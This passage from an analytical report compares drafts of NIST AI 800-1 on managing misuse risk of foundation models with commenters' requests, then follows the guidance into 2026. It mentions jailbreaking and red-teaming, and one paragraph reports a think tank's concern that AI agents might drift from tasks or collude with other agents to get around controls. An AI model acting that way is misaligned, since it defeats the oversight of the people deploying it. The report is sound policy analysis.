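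These appendices draw on tests that the institute ran with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the October memorandum had called for guidance on testing. Their agreement with the group's work on measurement may therefore reflect the institute's own experience and the instructions it was given.

### The supply chain, accidents and smaller changes

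A new section of the January draft describes what eight kinds of participants can do, from cloud providers and app stores to government agencies and users. For example, a platform that hosts models can ban harmful uses in its terms of service and report evidence of misuse. This fits the Berkeley group's principle that each organization should handle the risks it is best placed to manage. Like the group's profile, the draft is still written mainly for the original developer.

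The institute added that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources. Barrett and colleagues intend their guidance for every developer of these models, whatever its size, including those that plan to use a model only internally. The two positions are compatible if small developers do the same work with fewer resources, but less so if they skip parts of it.

The draft still excludes accidental harm, but the institute moved the exclusion from an endnote to a footnote on the same page as the scope, where readers are more likely to see it. In Appendix D, the institute departs slightly from this exclusion by suggesting that developers may also assess unintentional harm from researchers who lack safety expertise. This would cover a careless biologist who follows a model's instructions, but not a model that causes harm while pursuing its own goals. The suggestion is a small step toward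 the group's wider scope. The institute moved away from that scope by removing deception from the introduction's examples of misuse, although the definition of a dual-use foundation model still mentions it.

The remaining changes of note are smaller:

| Practice | July draft | January draft | Compared with the group's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.3, identifying risks | Begin with threat profiles and forecast the model's abilities last | Begin with the forecast, then write threat profiles and estimate both likelihood and impact | Slightly toward: the profile also rates likelihood and magnitude |
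| 4.1, timing of tests | Consider periodic tests during development if forecasts are uncertain | Test during training, after training and within a finished product | Toward: the group wants frequent testing |
| 4.2, versions tested | Consider each level of access an attacker might have | Also consider testing with and without safeguards | Toward: the group wants testers to have a version that needs no jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards) |
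| 6.2, planning for incidents | Examples include restricting access to the model | Examples cover only stronger or new safeguards | Slightly away: the group values the ability to withdraw a model |
| 6.3, reporting problems | Channels for employees and contractors | Channels for the public as well | Toward: the group wants affected communities to be able to report problems |
| 6.5, bounties | Pay researchers who find and disclose flaws | Much the same | Neither |
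| 7.3, sharing incidents | Report to incident databases and other relevant parties | Name other model developers among those parties | Neither |

### Berkeley work in the endnotes

None of the January draft's 111 endnotes cites a publication from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The draft still recommends beginning with cheaper tests, but it omits the note that cited the center's paper on benchmarks and red teams. Another paper from that note, on hacking challenges, is cited in the cyber appendix. The institute may have dropped the note while shortening the passage, so the omission does not show that it rejected the center's paper.

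Two names in the new endnotes also appear in the Berkeley profile's author list. The institute cited a widely used test of general knowledge by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and a 2022 paper on AI and cyber defense that a Krystal Jackson co-wrote for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both works predate the July draft, and the Berkeley center published neither.

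## Other commenters, and the guidance after January 2025

The January draft is consistent with several of the Berkeley group's points, but also with points made by other commenters. NIST said the institute had revised the draft to make it more usable and to incorporate feedback, and credited "a variety of stakeholders" with strengthening it. NIST did not name them or link any of the five main changes to a particular comment.

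### Why a match proves little

When an agency makes a change that someone asked for, the match is informative only if the change was unlikely to happen anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out giving a comment a 20% chance of having swayed the agency on some point. If it did, the change would appear in the revision 90% of the time. If it did not, the change would still appear 60% of the time, because many other people asked for it. Seeing the change then raises the chance that the comment mattered only to 27%:

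(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.27

If nobody else had asked for the change, and the agency had no reason of its own to make it, the 60% might be 5%, and the same calculation would give 82%. An unusual request that the agency grants is therefore much better evidence of influence than a popular one.

Commenters on the July draft also disagreed with each other, so almost any revision would have matched what some of them wanted.

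### The supply chain

Commenters often asked for guidance for companies other than the original developer. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) supported the July draft but asked for similar guidance for others in the supply chain, arguing that developers are not best placed to reduce every type of risk. SIIA's reason was that the risk of misuse depends heavily on who uses a model and how, which the developer of an open model may never learn.

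Schuett, Williams and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, made a related point in their own names. They asked in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* (2024) for more guidance on how developers should deal with the companies that build on their models and those that supply computing power.

The January draft's section on eight kinds of participants meets these requests. It also fits the Berkeley group's views, but so many people made these requests that the section is almost no evidence of any one commenter's influence.

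### Marginal risk and open models

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, wrote the most hostile of these comments. In its submission on *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, TechFreedom (2024) argued that the July draft ignored marginal risk and discouraged developers from releasing model weights. It pointed out that advice on preventing theft makes little sense for a model anyone can download, and that nobody can roll back such a model after release. It wanted separate documents for open and closed models, or at least a clear statement of which practices apply to each.

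The complaint about marginal risk was overstated. The July draft already recommended that developers compare the help a model provides with that available from existing tools, and weigh the model's benefits when setting thresholds. TechFreedom had a stronger case when it said the institute had not worked out which practices a developer of open models could follow.

Several of the January changes fit TechFreedom's comment. The institute put marginal risk into the draft's scope, added "if necessary" to the objective on theft, narrowed its warning about sharing weights, and removed the option to cancel a release. The last change is the most interesting because fewer people are likely to have raised it. But TechFreedom quoted the phrase "modified, delayed, or canceled" only as part of a broader complaint, and did not ask the institute to delete "canceled".

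A simpler explanation for the change on marginal risk is that the Commerce Department had an obvious reason to make two of its own documents consistent, regardless of the comments. Four days after the July draft, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like NIST is part of the department, released a report that recommended judging open models by the risks and benefits they add compared with closed models and other technologies. TechFreedom based its argument on that report, and SIIA and Stanford HAI also cited it.

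Other commenters also supported staged release, the January addition closest to the Berkeley group's earlier work. MIRI's *Request for Comments on the AISI Draft Document* (2024) advised developers of powerful models to prefer an API to releasing the weights, so that they could withdraw a model that turned out to be more capable than they had thought. Schuett and colleagues wanted open developers to consider alternatives to releasing weights, and not to release the weights of a model more capable than any existing one. Although SIIA defended open models, it quoted its earlier advice to NTIA, which listed staged release among the ways to reduce their risks.

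### Thresholds and proportionality

The GovAI researchers and MIRI disagreed about risk thresholds. Schuett and colleagues agreed with Koessler and colleagues that companies should base release decisions mainly on limits to a model's abilities, and use risk thresholds to help set those limits.

MIRI wanted numerical risk thresholds, such as a promise not to deploy a model with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths. It wanted independent experts to at least review the thresholds, and ideally to set or approve them. MIRI acknowledged that nobody yet has a good way to tell whether a developer has crossed such a threshold. For the most severe risks, it therefore asked for an independently assessed safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

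In January the institute moved to matching mitigations with expected abilities, which is much closer to the GovAI position. However, the July draft had cited Koessler's paper, which Schuett and another of the five, Markus Anderljung, co-wrote, so the institute knew their view before they commented, just as it knew the Berkeley group's work on benchmarks. Schuett also belonged to a task force in the institute's consortium of outside organizations and may have had other chances to make the argument to it. The institute did not follow the advice completely, since it no longer asked developers to set the risk thresholds that were supposed to inform the limits.

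The GovAI researchers' main general request was that a developer's effort be proportionate to the risk its model poses and to what the developer can afford. They estimated that at least 180 publicly released models were big enough to meet the size part of the definition, and that few if any of them posed serious risks. They suggested that the most extensive practices apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of less capable models could write fewer and simpler threat profiles and skip the safety case.

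The January draft allows practices to vary with a developer's size and resources, and NIST described its changes for open developers as supporting "proportional application". This partly meets the request, but a company's size is a poor guide to risk because a small company can release a very capable model. Computing power is also an imperfect guide, as the GovAI researchers acknowledged, but it relates to the model itself.

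### Immature methods and the order of the work

SIIA and MIRI both thought the July draft made risk management sound more developed than it was. SIIA wanted the institute to supply technical guidance for every practice and to label a practice "aspirational" where no such guidance existed. Colorado had already built NIST guidance into its AI law, and SIIA worried that another state or a regulator might require companies to follow a practice that nobody knew how to carry out.

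MIRI wanted the institute to separate what developers can do now from future goals, for nearly the opposite reason. It feared that unreliable tests would give developers a false sense of security, and it thought that great uncertainty about a powerful model could be a reason not to release it widely.

NIST did not list an "aspirational" label among its main changes, but it did provide more technical guidance in the new appendices. That meets part of SIIA's request, though mostly for testing.

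Stanford HAI had asked for more specific guidance on testing. It noted that only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce, and it wanted companies to report details such as prompts and settings and, where possible, to release the code and data. It also cited a finding that changing only a prompt's format could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so a developer that tries only one format could badly underestimate a model. The new appendix on measurement covers the choice of tests at length, but helping developers choose tests does not by itself let outsiders check the results.

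In its response to the request for comments, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended ordering the objectives by stage of a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives but added a diagram of the AI lifecycle and more detail on when to do each task. Companies can now see more easily what to do first, although they still have to assemble the sequence from several objectives.

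Some narrower requests fared as follows:

| Request | Who made it | Result in the January draft |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guidance for open and closed models | TechFreedom | No: one document, with adjustments for open developers |
| Separate objectives for collecting information about misuse and responding to it | IAPS | No: Objective 6 still covers both |
| Company safety frameworks like those promised in Seoul | Schuett and colleagues | Partly: developers may align their transparency reports with such promises |
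| A procedure for shutting down models found to be dangerous | MIRI | No: the examples for planning incident responses no longer include restricting access |
| More support for tests by third parties | Stanford HAI | Mixed: good-faith researchers keep their protection, but red teams need not be independent |

Requests for guidance beyond misuse did not change the draft's scope. MIRI and the Center for AI Policy raised accidents or misalignment, and Stanford HAI asked more generally for guidance on risks other than misuse. MIRI added that these risks overlap with misuse, because a malicious user may also be careless, for example by using a model to speed up unsafe AI development. The institute could have accepted these points and still left them for another document, as MIRI had suggested.

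### Who took credit

Some commenters saw their own advice in the revision. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, announced that NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". The Center for AI Policy was more careful in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), welcoming "several changes aligned with our earlier feedback". It gave the example of added detail on timing across the AI lifecycle, which IAPS had also requested.

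The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, also found several of its own themes in the new draft. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, CDT particularly praised the advice for other companies in the supply chain, which Stanford, SIIA and the GovAI researchers had all requested. All of these groups may have contributed to the changes, but none could tell from the published draft whether the institute would have made the same changes without them.

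### The second round of comments

The institute took comments on the January draft until March 15, 2025. Some concerned the passages that had moved away from the Berkeley group's published positions. The Center for AI Policy asked that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Otherwise, a company could test its model first and then choose a limit that the model meets. The center also wanted the institute to specify which documents developers should share outside their public reports, and to encourage promises not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns.

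CDT wanted independent experts to help write threat profiles, design tests and carry out red-teaming. It accepted that some information is too sensitive to share freely, but thought developers should not rely only on their own staff, who have a stake in the result. It also asked the institute to protect users' privacy. Developers can, for instance, look for misuse in anonymized, aggregated data without reading everyone's conversations.

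In its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in Oakland, suggested treating a model itself as a possible insider threat. It was concerned that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might use authorized access to drift from their tasks or even collude with other agents to get around controls. This stretches the idea of misuse, because no person has to intend the harm.

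The think tank also proposed a new Practice 6.6, which would have developers track the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed and why their safeguards failed, and then update their methods. It preferred a seven-stage lifecycle to the draft's, whose stages overlap and make it harder to assign a safeguard to a particular point.

### Still a draft

The institute's original mandate for the guidance came from Biden's order. President Trump rescinded that order five days after the institute published the second draft, but the comment period continued.

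In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The new name left out "safety", but the institute's work still included guidance. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes Lutnick's instructions as including guidelines and best practices "to measure and improve the security of AI systems". Parts of AI 800-1 would have fitted that description.

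NIST does not appear to have finished AI 800-1. In March 2026, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) still listed it as a second public draft and invited comments by a deadline that had passed a year earlier. NIST had last updated the page on January 17, 2025. On December 6, 2026, the newest item about AI 800-1 on the center's news list was the announcement of the second draft, and the list showed neither a final version nor a withdrawal. NIST most likely left the guidance as a draft without formally abandoning it.

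The center later published other guidance, mostly on narrower subjects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requested comments on a draft of AI 800-2 by March 31, 2026. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of model tests, and AI 800-4 covers practices and challenges after deployment. The center also evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

By late 2026 the center had a new name, abbreviated CAISSI. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a September executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". On November 24, NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) that it would accept comments on another draft, SP 2400-801, until February 22, 2027.

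Like the January appendices, this newest draft addresses uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do. But uplift is only one part of AI 800-1, which also covers theft, safeguards, release decisions and incidents. NIST has not announced a replacement for the whole procedure.

In August 2026, the White House finalized its own voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it took anything from AI 800-1.
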